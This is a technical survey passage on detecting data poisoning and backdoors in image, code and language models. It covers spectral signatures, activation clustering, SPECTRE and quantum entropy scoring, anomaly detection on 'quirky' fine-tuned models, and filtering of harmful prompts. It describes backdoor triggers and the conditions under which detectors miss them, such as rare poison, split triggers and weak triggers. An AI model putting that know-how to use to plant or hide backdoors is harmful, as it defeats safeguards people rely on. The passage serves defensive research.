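The full results cover 18 attacks at each of the two rates. With 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after filtering in any run. After retraining, attack success was always within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's error. Accuracy on ordinary test images was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained without poisoned images.

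Removal worked best against the strongest attacks. In the runs with 250 poisoned images, the algorithm left at most one behind for each of the twelve attacks that succeeded at least 95% of the time. For the six weaker attacks, it left between one and 57. We would expect this pattern if learning the trigger creates the signal.

Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit because, on average, they removed the most poisoned images there. A defender can't choose a layer this way without already knowing which images are poisoned, but the method also worked at many of the other late layers.

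### How large the gap was

The changes in the singular values allow a comparison between these attacks and the theory. Adding 500 poisoned planes to the 5,000 birds moved the class average by 6.2. The average moves by εΔ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means. Here ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, so the gap between the means was about 68. The largest singular value for clean birds, 1,194, corresponds to a variance of 285. The gap added ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or about 384, making it the largest source of variance.

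The effect was larger for cars labelled as cats. The top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. The gap was about 81, which added about 539 of variance to a class whose largest clean variance was 207.

Neither gap is large enough for Lemma 3.1, which would require about 137 for the birds and 117 for the cats, so the method worked on real images without meeting the condition that guarantees it. If the birds' gap had stayed at 68 at the lower rate, with 250 poisoned images, it would have added only about 210, less than the 285 already present. This fits the weaker results at that rate.

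### Why pixels, length and random directions fail

Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on the images. They turned off the random flips and shifts normally applied to the training images so that the trigger stayed in the same place, but the signal was still too weak. Changing a single pixel alters a picture far less than differences in background, lighting and pose do. Training pushes a classifier to discard much of that variation while amplifying the trigger.

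Even in the network's activations, the defender needs the right direction. The lengths of the activation vectors overlapped a lot between the two groups. The bird figures suggest why. The gap is almost perpendicular to the average bird activation, so a displacement of 68 lengthens the average vector only from 79 to about 103. Ordinary variation in every other direction also affects the length. A random direction does worse, because in d dimensions it typically captures only 1/√d of the gap. With 1,000 dimensions, about 2 of the 68 would remain.

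### Activation clustering

A second method from 2018 uses the same activations but looks for two groups instead of outliers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues take the last hidden layer's activations for one class and reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. They then split the activations into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters.

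K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender must decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split roughly in proportion to the poison.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score, which measures how distinct two clusters are, was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.15 for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
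- **Retraining.** They trained a new network without the suspect cluster and used it to classify the missing examples. It mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned ones the class they originally came from. This was the most reliable test, though also the most expensive.

With 10% poison in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering the model's activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also made no errors on a set of movie reviews in which the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

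Like the spectral method, clustering can fail when the gap is small or the poison is rare. Separating a minority from the rest reduces the variance within clusters by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², the same quantity that makes the gap visible in the spectrum. If that quantity is small, k-means can reduce the variance more by splitting the examples along some harmless difference. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

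Chen and colleagues explain the separation differently from Tran and colleagues. A plane labelled as a bird still looks like a plane, and the network must tell genuine planes from genuine birds, so the poisoned picture's activation stays close to those of other planes. In their plots of MNIST activations, poisoned digits lie near the genuine digits of their original class, which supports this explanation. Both mechanisms could operate together, but for prompts, Tran and colleagues' mechanism needs a trigger that training has strengthened, while Chen and colleagues' needs only a distinction that the model has already learned.

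Both groups also tested classes with more internal variety. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets", and removal still left at most six poisoned images in any run. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and sorted more than 99.8% of examples correctly. The merged labels made these tests easier than they look, because the networks no longer had to tell cats from dogs or 7s from 8s. Chen and colleagues observed that the three digits were much closer to one another than to the poison. A language model has to represent topic and language to predict text, so harmless variety among prompts is unlikely to shrink in the same way.

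### Code models need more than one direction

Many models that process program code produce a sequence of words instead of choosing a class, so the defender has no class label to group examples by. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the spectral method to models that read the body of a function and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs, and were either fixed (the same code every time) or grammatical (generated at random from a set of rules).

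They found that the top singular vector was not always enough, so they replaced the score with the length of the projection on the top k vectors:

score = √((r·v₁)² + … + (r·vₖ)²)

Here r is the centred activation. Setting k to 1 gives the original ranking, and setting it to the number of dimensions gives total distance from the mean. They reason that a structural change to code may appear in many dimensions at once. Another possible reason is that some harmless difference between functions outweighs the gap, as language did in the earlier example. A larger k can then include the gap, but it also adds more harmless variation to the score. Raising k greatly increased the share of poison found in several tests, though not steadily, and they settled on a k of 10. SPECTRE, a later method, rescales the data first.

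The choice of activation mattered at least as much. One test used code2seq, a model that reads a program's syntax tree, with a fixed trigger and 5% poison. Spectral detection found only 17.6% of the poison when it used the encoder's output. It found 96.9% when it used the vectors produced by the decoder's attention mechanism, and retraining then cut attack success to 2.2%. The result was reversed on a simpler sequence model with 1% poison in Java code, where detection found 99.6% of the poison using the encoder's output and none using the attention vectors.

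Removing nearly all the poisoned examples may not stop the attack. Against a grammatical trigger on code2seq, the method removed 96.0% of roughly 26,000 poisoned examples, leaving about 1,000, and the attack still worked 31.6% of the time after retraining.

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) tested the spectral method and activation clustering on code-completion models they had poisoned to suggest insecure settings, such as a weak encryption mode. They even let the defender use the attacker's own files. On models based on GPT-2, an early transformer language model, the spectral method caught 43% to 83% of poisoned files. In all four tests it flagged at least as large a share of clean files, so random selection would have done at least as well. Activation clustering caught 73% to 92% of poisoned files but also flagged 41% to 81% of clean ones.

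### Retuning the method in 2025

Later studies of code models mostly kept k at 10 and the removal quota at 1.5ε. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, checked how far these settings were from the best available. They tried seven values of k between 1 and 50, activations from two code models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two removal quotas, 10% and 15% of the data. They tested the combinations against three triggers, including an adaptive one that changes to suit the surrounding code, and measured attack success after retraining:

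| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, but this covers only the six of the nine scenarios in which another setting was better. In one of those six, only the quality of the model's ordinary output improved. Across all nine scenarios, the average improvement is about 28 points. The researchers also picked the best settings after seeing the results, which a defender facing an unknown attack cannot do.

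At 1% poison, settings with k of at least 10 left an average attack success of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for smaller values. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which a rarer group's direction ranks lower among the eigenvectors. Le and colleagues recommend a small k at higher poison rates, but the evidence is weak because the averages differ by only 6.4 points at 5% poison and 1.5 at 10%, well within their margins of error.

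One likely reason the defence did worse when there was more poison is its removal quota. Removing 10% of the data leaves a lot of room for error when 1% is poisoned and none when 10% is. The number of poisoned examples left behind also matters, because missing 2% of a large group can leave more than missing 10% of a small one. Le and colleagues found that the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide, at 0.76, but a defender can't calculate either figure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

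On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, raising k from 10 to 50 at a 1% poisoning rate cut the grammatical trigger's success rate from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time.

A backdoor can also work reliably and leave almost no spectral trace. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plant triggers that let a model's owner prove the model is theirs. In one code-summarisation test, 5% of the training examples carried the watermark. Watermarked examples made up only 4.4% to 6.6% of those the spectral method removed, about what random removal would give, yet the watermark still worked 96% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor detection to weak triggers that barely change the distribution of activations. Their result counts against the idea that learning a trigger must make its examples stand out, and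 an attacker could aim for the same effect.

### Scoring each example separately

Some newer filters score each training example without comparing it to others. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the change to the model's output layer that would make the example's answer more likely. It then scores how evenly the gradient's 16 largest singular values are spread, from near 0 if one value dominates to 1 if all are equal. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn the ordinary task and the trigger together.

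The filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't require poisoned examples to be a minority, and it reportedly works when they make up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. On Llama-2-7B, a language model, it caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. It also discarded a lot of good data. On one question-answering dataset, only a little over half of the flagged examples were poisoned. All the attacks taught the model to append an invitation to click a malicious link, an unusually conspicuous change that may have made the poison easier to detect. The method also needs the answer paired with each training question, which an incoming prompt doesn't have.

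### Which assumptions hold for harmful prompts

The spectral signatures algorithm assumes that the defender can group examples by class and knows an upper limit on ε, and that training has amplified the trigger.

The first assumption fails for prompts, which arrive without class labels. Pooling them mixes prompts that differ in topic, language and length. It can also make harmful prompts a smaller share of the data, which increases the gap that Lemma 3.1 requires. Grouping prompts by topic or language might recover some of the advantage of class labels.

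The second assumption is harder to justify for prompts, but an operator can estimate a limit on ε from past traffic. However, the algorithm always flags a fixed number of examples. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 0.5%, it flags 75 of them even if none is harmful. Wrongly flagging training examples only loses some data, but here it would affect 75 users with ordinary requests.

Amplification does not occur here, because a finished model has not learned to connect these prompts with an attacker's chosen label. Safety training may provide a substitute, since it teaches a model to respond differently to harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' explanation requires only that the model has learned a distinction. Experiments would have to measure whether this one produces a large enough gap.

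Retraining also means that a filter for poisoned data can miss some examples and still work. In the worst CIFAR-10 run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, but the backdoor still almost disappeared once the model was retrained. A filter for harmful prompts with the same miss rate would let 57 of every 250 through to the model.

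## Measuring against normal variation by whitening and quantum entropy scores

A spectral method flags the wrong inputs when its top eigenvector tracks a harmless difference, such as language. A defender can correct for this by measuring displacement along each direction in units of the normal variation in that direction. If harmless prompts often differ by 30 along the direction that tracks language, a displacement of 30 there is normal, but it would be highly unusual along a direction where they usually differ by 1.

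### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Whitening rescales activations so that harmless ones vary equally in every direction. If harmless activations have mean μ_D and covariance matrix Σ_D, the whitened version of an activation x is

z = Σ_D^(−1/2) (x − μ_D)

The matrix Σ_D^(−1/2) divides the component of x − μ_D along each eigenvector of Σ_D by the harmless standard deviation in that direction. The length of z is the Mahalanobis distance of x from the harmless mean:

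√((x − μ_D)ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ (x − μ_D))

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the plain method failed when the harmful prompt was at (2, 2). Ordinary distance doesn't help either, because two of the harmless prompts are exactly as far from the harmless mean as the harmful one. But the harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 2 along (1, −1) and only 1 along (1, 1), so whitening halves distances along (1, −1) and leaves distances along (1, 1) unchanged. Across all five prompts, the variance along (1, −1) drops from 3.2 to 0.8, while the variance along (1, 1) stays at 2.08. The top eigenvector therefore points towards the harmful prompt after whitening.

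| Activation | Top-eigenvector score before whitening | Top-eigenvector score after whitening | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 8 | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| (−2, 2) | 8 | 0.32 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 3.92 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2), harmful | 0 | 5.12 | 2.83 |

The margin between 5.12 and 3.92 is small because the harmful prompt pulls the overall mean towards itself. If the defender knows the harmless mean and measures from it, the harmful prompt scores 8 and no harmless one scores more than 2.

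Whitening also solves the language example by reducing the variance along the language direction from 100 to 1. The gap of 30 is at right angles to that direction, so whitening leaves it unchanged, while the gap that Lemma 3.1 requires at ε = 5% falls from 110 to 11.

The Mahalanobis distance can score a single prompt without a batch, but it gives no direction extra weight, so noise from thousands of dimensions can hide the gap between harmful and normal prompts, as it does for total distance. To do better, a defender has to whiten a whole batch and then look for directions in which it still varies more than normal prompts do.

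### Estimating normal variation

All of this depends on knowing Σ_D, and a defender with an unlabelled mixture can't compute it directly. Using the covariance of the mixture instead defeats the purpose. Every direction then has variance exactly 1, including the direction of the gap, so no eigenvector stands out. The gap itself also shrinks. If its length would be m after whitening with the covariance within each group, whitening with the mixture's covariance reduces it to

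m / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)m²)

At ε = 5%, this can never exceed 4.6, however far away the harmful prompts are. The gap of 30 in the language example would shrink to 4.5.

A trusted reference set avoids this problem, but it has to be large. Suppose a defender estimates Σ_D from 5,000 harmless activations with 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimate will be about 0.009. Whitening divides by that number, so new harmless activations will appear to have a variance of about 110 in that direction, and some will look like extreme outliers. With the same 5,000 activations and only 100 dimensions, whitening inflates the variance by at most a factor of about 1.4. For this reason, practical methods usually reduce the number of dimensions before whitening.

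### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, a defender still has to decide how many directions to use. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used a fixed number of top singular vectors and gave them all equal weight. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, use every direction but give more weight to those with higher variance. If μ_F and Σ_F are the mean and covariance of the whole set after whitening, the quantum entropy score of a point x is

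τ(x) = (x − μ_F)ᵀ U (x − μ_F), where U = exp(αΣ_F) / tr exp(αΣ_F)

Here exp is the matrix exponential, which keeps the eigenvectors of a matrix and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ, and tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. Written out by eigenvector, the score is a weighted sum of squared projections,

τ(x) = w₁(v₁·(x − μ_F))² + … + w_d(v_d·(x − μ_F))²

in which the weight wⱼ is proportional to e^(αλⱼ) and the weights add up to 1.

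The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours high-variance directions. At α = 0 all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the weight moves to the top eigenvector, and the score approaches the squared projection used by Tran and colleagues. The name "quantum entropy" comes from how Dong and colleagues derive U, as the weighting that maximises α times the variance it captures plus its von Neumann entropy. This entropy is a quantity from quantum mechanics that is largest when the weights are equal.

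In their experiments, Dong and colleagues first divide Σ_F by its largest eigenvalue so that a given α has the same effect on different data sets. They recommend α = 4, which gives a direction with half the top variance e^(−2), or about 14%, of the top direction's weight.

An intermediate α helps when there are several kinds of outlier. Suppose that harmless activations are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Two harmful groups, A and B, each make up 2% of the set and have the same internal spread. Group A is displaced by 16 along one direction and group B by 14 along a perpendicular one, with half of each group on either side of the mean. The variance is then 6.12 along A's direction, 4.92 along B's and 1 in all the others. If the defender has enough data to know these values exactly, the three scores catch the following shares at a 1% false-positive rate:

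| Score | Group A caught | Group B caught |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (α = 0) | 67% | 43% |
| Quantum entropy score (α = 4) | nearly all | nearly all |
| Top eigenvector (α → ∞) | nearly all | 1% |

Squared distance adds up noise from 4,094 irrelevant directions. The top eigenvector avoids that noise, but it is at right angles to group B's direction, so it flags B's members no more often than harmless prompts. At α = 4, the quantum entropy score gives B's direction about 13 times the weight of an ordinary direction, which is enough to separate the group.

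Dong and colleagues tested the score on three kinds of data. The first was synthetic and resembled this example. In the second, the normal points were word embeddings from a passage of Sherlock Holmes and the outliers came from Wikipedia articles. The third was a set of small photographs, some with an artificial dead pixel. For the two real data sets, they computed the whitening matrix from separate clean data, such as another passage of Sherlock Holmes. The score beat both of its extremes on all three data sets over a wide range of α, and on the synthetic data its lead over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions. But outliers made up 20% of the data in these tests, far more than the share of harmful prompts an operator would expect.

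Quantum entropy scores also speed up the iterative filter, which may otherwise need as many rounds as there are dimensions. Dong and colleagues prove that with these scores, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the logarithm of the dimension.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a defence against backdoors from 2021, combines whitening with quantum entropy scores and needs no trusted data. It works on the same activations as the original spectral signatures method, one class at a time, in five steps:

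1. Subtract the mean and project the activations on their top k singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean activations with a robust method that tolerates a share ε of bad points.
3. Whiten all the activations with these estimates.
4. Compute quantum entropy scores with α = 4.
5. Remove as many examples as the original method would, starting with the highest scores, and retrain the network.

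The second step replaces the trusted reference set. It relies on the clean activations being roughly Gaussian, because the variance of a Gaussian variable determines how much its square varies. Suppose that along some direction 95% of points are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% lie at +10 or −10 in equal numbers. The total variance is 5.95. If all the data were Gaussian with that variance, the squared values would have a variance of about 71, but their actual variance is about 467. The algorithm finds the quadratic function of the activations with the largest excess of this kind, removes the points where the function takes extreme values, and repeats until no large excess remains. It works on differences between pairs of points, so it doesn't need the mean. Once it has estimated the covariance, a filter like the one in the second section estimates the mean.

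The guarantee for this estimator requires a number of samples proportional to d²/ε². Ignoring constants, that is 6.7 billion samples for 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, while each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images. Projecting onto 50 directions reduces the requirement to a million, which is still far too many, so SPECTRE's success is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later gave a first theoretical justification for this kind of filtering, but only in a simplified setting.

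If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction of the gap between clean and poisoned data. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data is far from Gaussian, which makes the covariance estimate worse. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each, it removes the suspected examples, whitens the whole set with the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the set's average quantum entropy score. It keeps the k with the highest average, because removing the right examples should make the poisoned ones stand out most. Across the attacks tested, this removed 98.2% of the poisoned examples on average and 87.1% in the worst case, while a fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case. The average score also identified the attacked class every time the attack succeeded on more than a third of test images.

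### Fewer poisoned images

The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with pictures of trucks labelled as deer and a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The table gives the number of poisoned images each method removed and how often the attack worked after retraining.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
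|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |

The original method stops working as the number of poisoned images drops from 500 to 250, although the attack still works with far fewer. With 125 and 62 poisoned images, the method removed only clean images, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the increase may be chance. SPECTRE found the poison at every count except 15, where the attack didn't work anyway.

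An attacker can weaken the signal further by splitting the trigger. In one version, each poisoned image carries one of three different pixels, and the attacker puts all three on an image at test time. With 250 poisoned images, the original method found none and SPECTRE found 241.

In a test with 125 poisoned single-pixel images, quantum entropy scores alone found none of them. Whitening with the covariance of the contaminated data raised the count to 51, and whitening with the robust covariance estimate raised it to 124. We would expect the intermediate result if the poison inflates the covariance and so partly masks its own displacement.

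The two extremes of the quantum entropy score, squared distance and projection onto the top eigenvector, also each failed on some attacks, even after robust whitening. When 500 images were poisoned with a single pixel, their activations varied in many directions. The top eigenvector was 36 degrees away from the direction of the gap between poisoned and clean activations and did not separate them, while squared distance worked well. When 62 images were poisoned with three pixels, squared distance failed and the top eigenvector worked.

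SPECTRE's results were less consistent on nine other pairs of classes. It found at least 118 of 125 single-pixel poisoned images in every pair. When the 125 images were split among three pixels, it missed more than half of the poison in five of the nine pairs and found none in two. In the worst case, the attack still worked 67% of the time after retraining. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports similarly uneven results against DOORPING, an attack on the process of compressing a training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated the poison in some tests on pictures of house numbers, but its accuracy was never above 50% on the STL10 image collection.

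Another drawback of the robust estimate is that the algorithm may exclude a small group of harmless prompts in a rare language when it estimates normal variation, because such a group also departs from a Gaussian. Whitening would then make those prompts stand out more, along with any harmful ones. A trusted reference set that included the language would at least count it as part of normal variation.

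### Language models with planted faults

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same tools to a model's behaviour. The defender records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags later cases where it looks different, without needing to understand what the model is doing. Researchers have tested this on "quirky" language models, fine-tuned to give wrong answers in some contexts. The anomalies in these tests are wrong answers to harmless questions.

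Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 quirky models. Each model should answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule if the name is Bob. For addition, the Bob rule is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. For city populations, it is to say that a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the world's ten most populous countries.

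To detect Bob's answers, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to judge whether a statement was true and combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question. They fitted a mean and covariance to the vectors from Alice's easiest questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The best versions had a mean AUROC of 0.95.

A detector could achieve this result just by noticing that Alice was missing, since every trusted example contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test examples used twelve others of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer distinguished anomalous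 examples from trusted ones. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector then did no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

### Results with and without the test batch

With the new names, Johnston and colleagues compared two settings. In the "offline" setting, the detector can analyse the whole unlabelled test batch together with the trusted examples. Quantum entropy scores, measured from the trusted mean after whitening the batch with the trusted covariance, gave a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. In the "online" setting, the detector has only the trusted examples and must score each new input separately. Mahalanobis distance on activations gave 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the best of the other online methods reached 0.852 and 0.762.

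The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows AUROC after combining scores from all layers. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
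| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
| City population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| City's hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622* | 0.517* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571* | 0.532* |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* | 0.365* |

Much of the difference between the two models comes from the three tasks on which Llama had no quirk to detect. Without the marked tasks, the averages for quantum entropy scoring are about 0.93 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama. On city populations, detection was still close to chance for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

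The benefit of seeing the test batch was also concentrated in a few tasks. On Llama, about half of the total improvement over the Mahalanobis distance came from the sentiment task. Combining layers helped too. On Mistral, quantum entropy scores from single layers had an average AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.936 for all layers together.

Whitening removes only the variation found in the trusted set, so any new kind of harmless variation can dominate the scores. The science questions are an example. Over 99% of the easy, trusted examples had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard test examples had the answer "false". Johnston and colleagues had not intended this shift, but they kept the task to see how well the detectors would perform. On Llama the AUROC fell below 0.5, so correct-mode examples tended to look more anomalous than faulty ones.

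### What the detectors picked up

If the detectors were responding to mistakes, they should do badly on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy scoring had an AUROC of 0.926 on those questions and 0.964 on questions where the two kinds of character disagree. On Llama, it did slightly better when they agreed, at 0.806 against 0.766. So the detector mostly responds to the Bob-like context, whether or not the model's answer is wrong. The perfect detection score for Mistral on modular addition supports this, because the model had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character on that task. Fine-tuning may have taught it to represent the two sets of names differently without changing its answers.

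The distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations predicted fairly well whether a Mahalanobis detector would succeed. Johnston and colleagues squared this distance and divided it by the total variance. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, though the science questions were a notable exception. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, these ratios would correspond to distances of about 6 and 20 standard deviations.

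The quirky models resemble backdoored models more than they resemble a chatbot receiving harmful requests. Fine-tuning taught each one to connect certain names with a certain way of answering, much as training on poisoned data teaches a backdoored model to connect a pixel with a label. High AUROCs on the quirky models therefore support using these methods to find planted behaviour, but they are only indirect evidence that harmful prompts produce a gap of similar size.

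Anomalies were also common in the test batches, whereas SPECTRE was designed for rare ones. If half of a batch is anomalous, the gap adds 0.25‖Δ‖² to the variance. At a contamination rate of 0.5%, it adds about 0.005‖Δ‖², one-fiftieth as much. The advantage that quantum entropy scoring gained from the batch could therefore be much smaller on real traffic.

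## Finding harmful prompts in an unlabelled mixture

A chatbot operator's logs consist mostly of ordinary requests, with some unlabelled harmful ones mixed in. Two systems have applied spectral scores directly to such mixtures. One cleans the data used to fine-tune a language model, and the other flags harmful prompts to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each reduced or detected harm better than the methods it was compared with. It is much less clear whether they did so because harmful inputs dominated the spectrum.

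### Learning from guessed labels

Both systems build on SAL (Separate And Learn), a method for spotting images of a kind missing from a classifier's training data. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, designed it for a defender who has a labelled set of normal images and an unlabelled mixture of normal and unusual ones. It works in two stages:

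1. **Separate.** Train a classifier on the normal images and compute their average gradient. For each image in the mixture, compute the gradient for the label the classifier predicts and subtract that average. Score the image by its squared projection on the top singular vector of the results.
2. **Learn.** Treat the images that score above a threshold as outliers, and train a second classifier to tell them from the labelled normal images.

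The second classifier can judge new images one at a time and tolerate some wrong guesses from the first stage. The paper proves error bounds for both stages. With plenty of data and a classifier that is almost perfect on normal images, the first stage misses almost no outliers if the mixture's average gradient differs from the normal average by more than about √ε. Since only a share ε of the mixture causes that difference, the outliers' average gradient must differ from the normal average by more than about 1/√ε. Lemma 3.1 has the same dependence on ε.

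In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, outliers made up 10% of the mixture. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, SAL accepted 1.9% of outliers on average, compared with 42.8% for the best method without access to the mixture. The outliers in each test came from the same dataset as the outliers in the mixture, which made them easier to recognise.

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, moved the two stages to the activations of language models, in order to detect false answers. They dropped the labelled normal set and measured everything from the mean of the mixture. Their score is

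κ(x) = (1/k) × [s₁(v₁·(x − μ_F))² + … + s_k(v_k·(x − μ_F))²]

where v₁ to v_k are the top k singular vectors and s₁ to s_k are the singular values. The weights favour the strongest directions, though less sharply than quantum entropy scores do. SAL's theorems concern gradients measured from a clean reference, so they don't cover this version.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama-2-7B. The same kind of classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810. With 100 unlabelled answers instead of 512, HaloScope still reached 0.733. Using κ directly, without the second stage, gave worse results on all four datasets tested. Du and colleagues did use 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. Both systems for harmful content also rely on 100 labelled examples.

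### Cleaning fine-tuning data

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) introduced SAFT, which removes suspicious examples before fine-tuning. They drew 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels each pair harmful or harmless, and varied the harmful share from 10% to 30%. SAFT scores each pair by the unweighted average of its squared projections onto the top k singular vectors. It has no second stage, so the defender deletes the pairs that score above a threshold and fine-tunes on the rest.

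The table shows how well the score found harmful pairs at ε = 30% with Llama-2. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were harmful, and flagging at random would give 30%.

| Directions used | AUROC | Precision | Harmful pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 54% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.666 | 43% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.579 | 35% | 79% |

At these rates, using one direction removes about 980 pairs, 530 harmful and 450 harmless. Another 370 harmful pairs stay in the data, so contamination falls only from 30% to about 18%. Adding directions makes the ranking worse, presumably because the extra ones mostly carry harmless variation and the score weights all directions equally.

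The low AUROC may be related to where SAFT reads the activation. Choi and colleagues took it at the start of the answer because harmful and harmless pairs separated better there than at the end. A token in Llama-2 receives information only from earlier tokens, so an activation at that point reflects the question and almost nothing of the answer. If BeaverTails includes the same risky question with both a responsible answer and a harmful one, the two pairs will get nearly the same score.

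Squaring the projection also hurts detection more when contamination is this high. Suppose the two groups are normally distributed along the top eigenvector, with means two standard deviations apart. At ε = 30%, the harmful mean lies 1.4 standard deviations to one side of the overall mean and the harmless mean 0.6 to the other. The squared projection would then have an AUROC of only 0.68, while the signed projection would reach 0.92. At ε = 0.5%, the harmless mean would almost equal the overall mean, so squaring would lower the AUROC much less.

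Even so, the filter made fine-tuned models safer. Choi and colleagues measured harmfulness as the percentage of a model's responses that a moderation model flagged. At 25% contamination, SAFT reduced harmfulness from 39.9% to 28.8%, while removing the same number of pairs at random reduced it only to 37.9%. The benefit was smaller on a sample from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, where the harmful share was unknown. SAFT reduced harmfulness from 18.7% to 14.8%, but random removal reduced it to 16.3%, so about 60% of the improvement could have come from training on less data.

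### Better than perfect labels

At 30% contamination, the model trained on SAFT's selection scored 29.6 for harmfulness, compared with 32.0 for a model trained only on pairs that BeaverTails labels harmless. SAFT's lower score is odd, because its selection still contained hundreds of harmful pairs.

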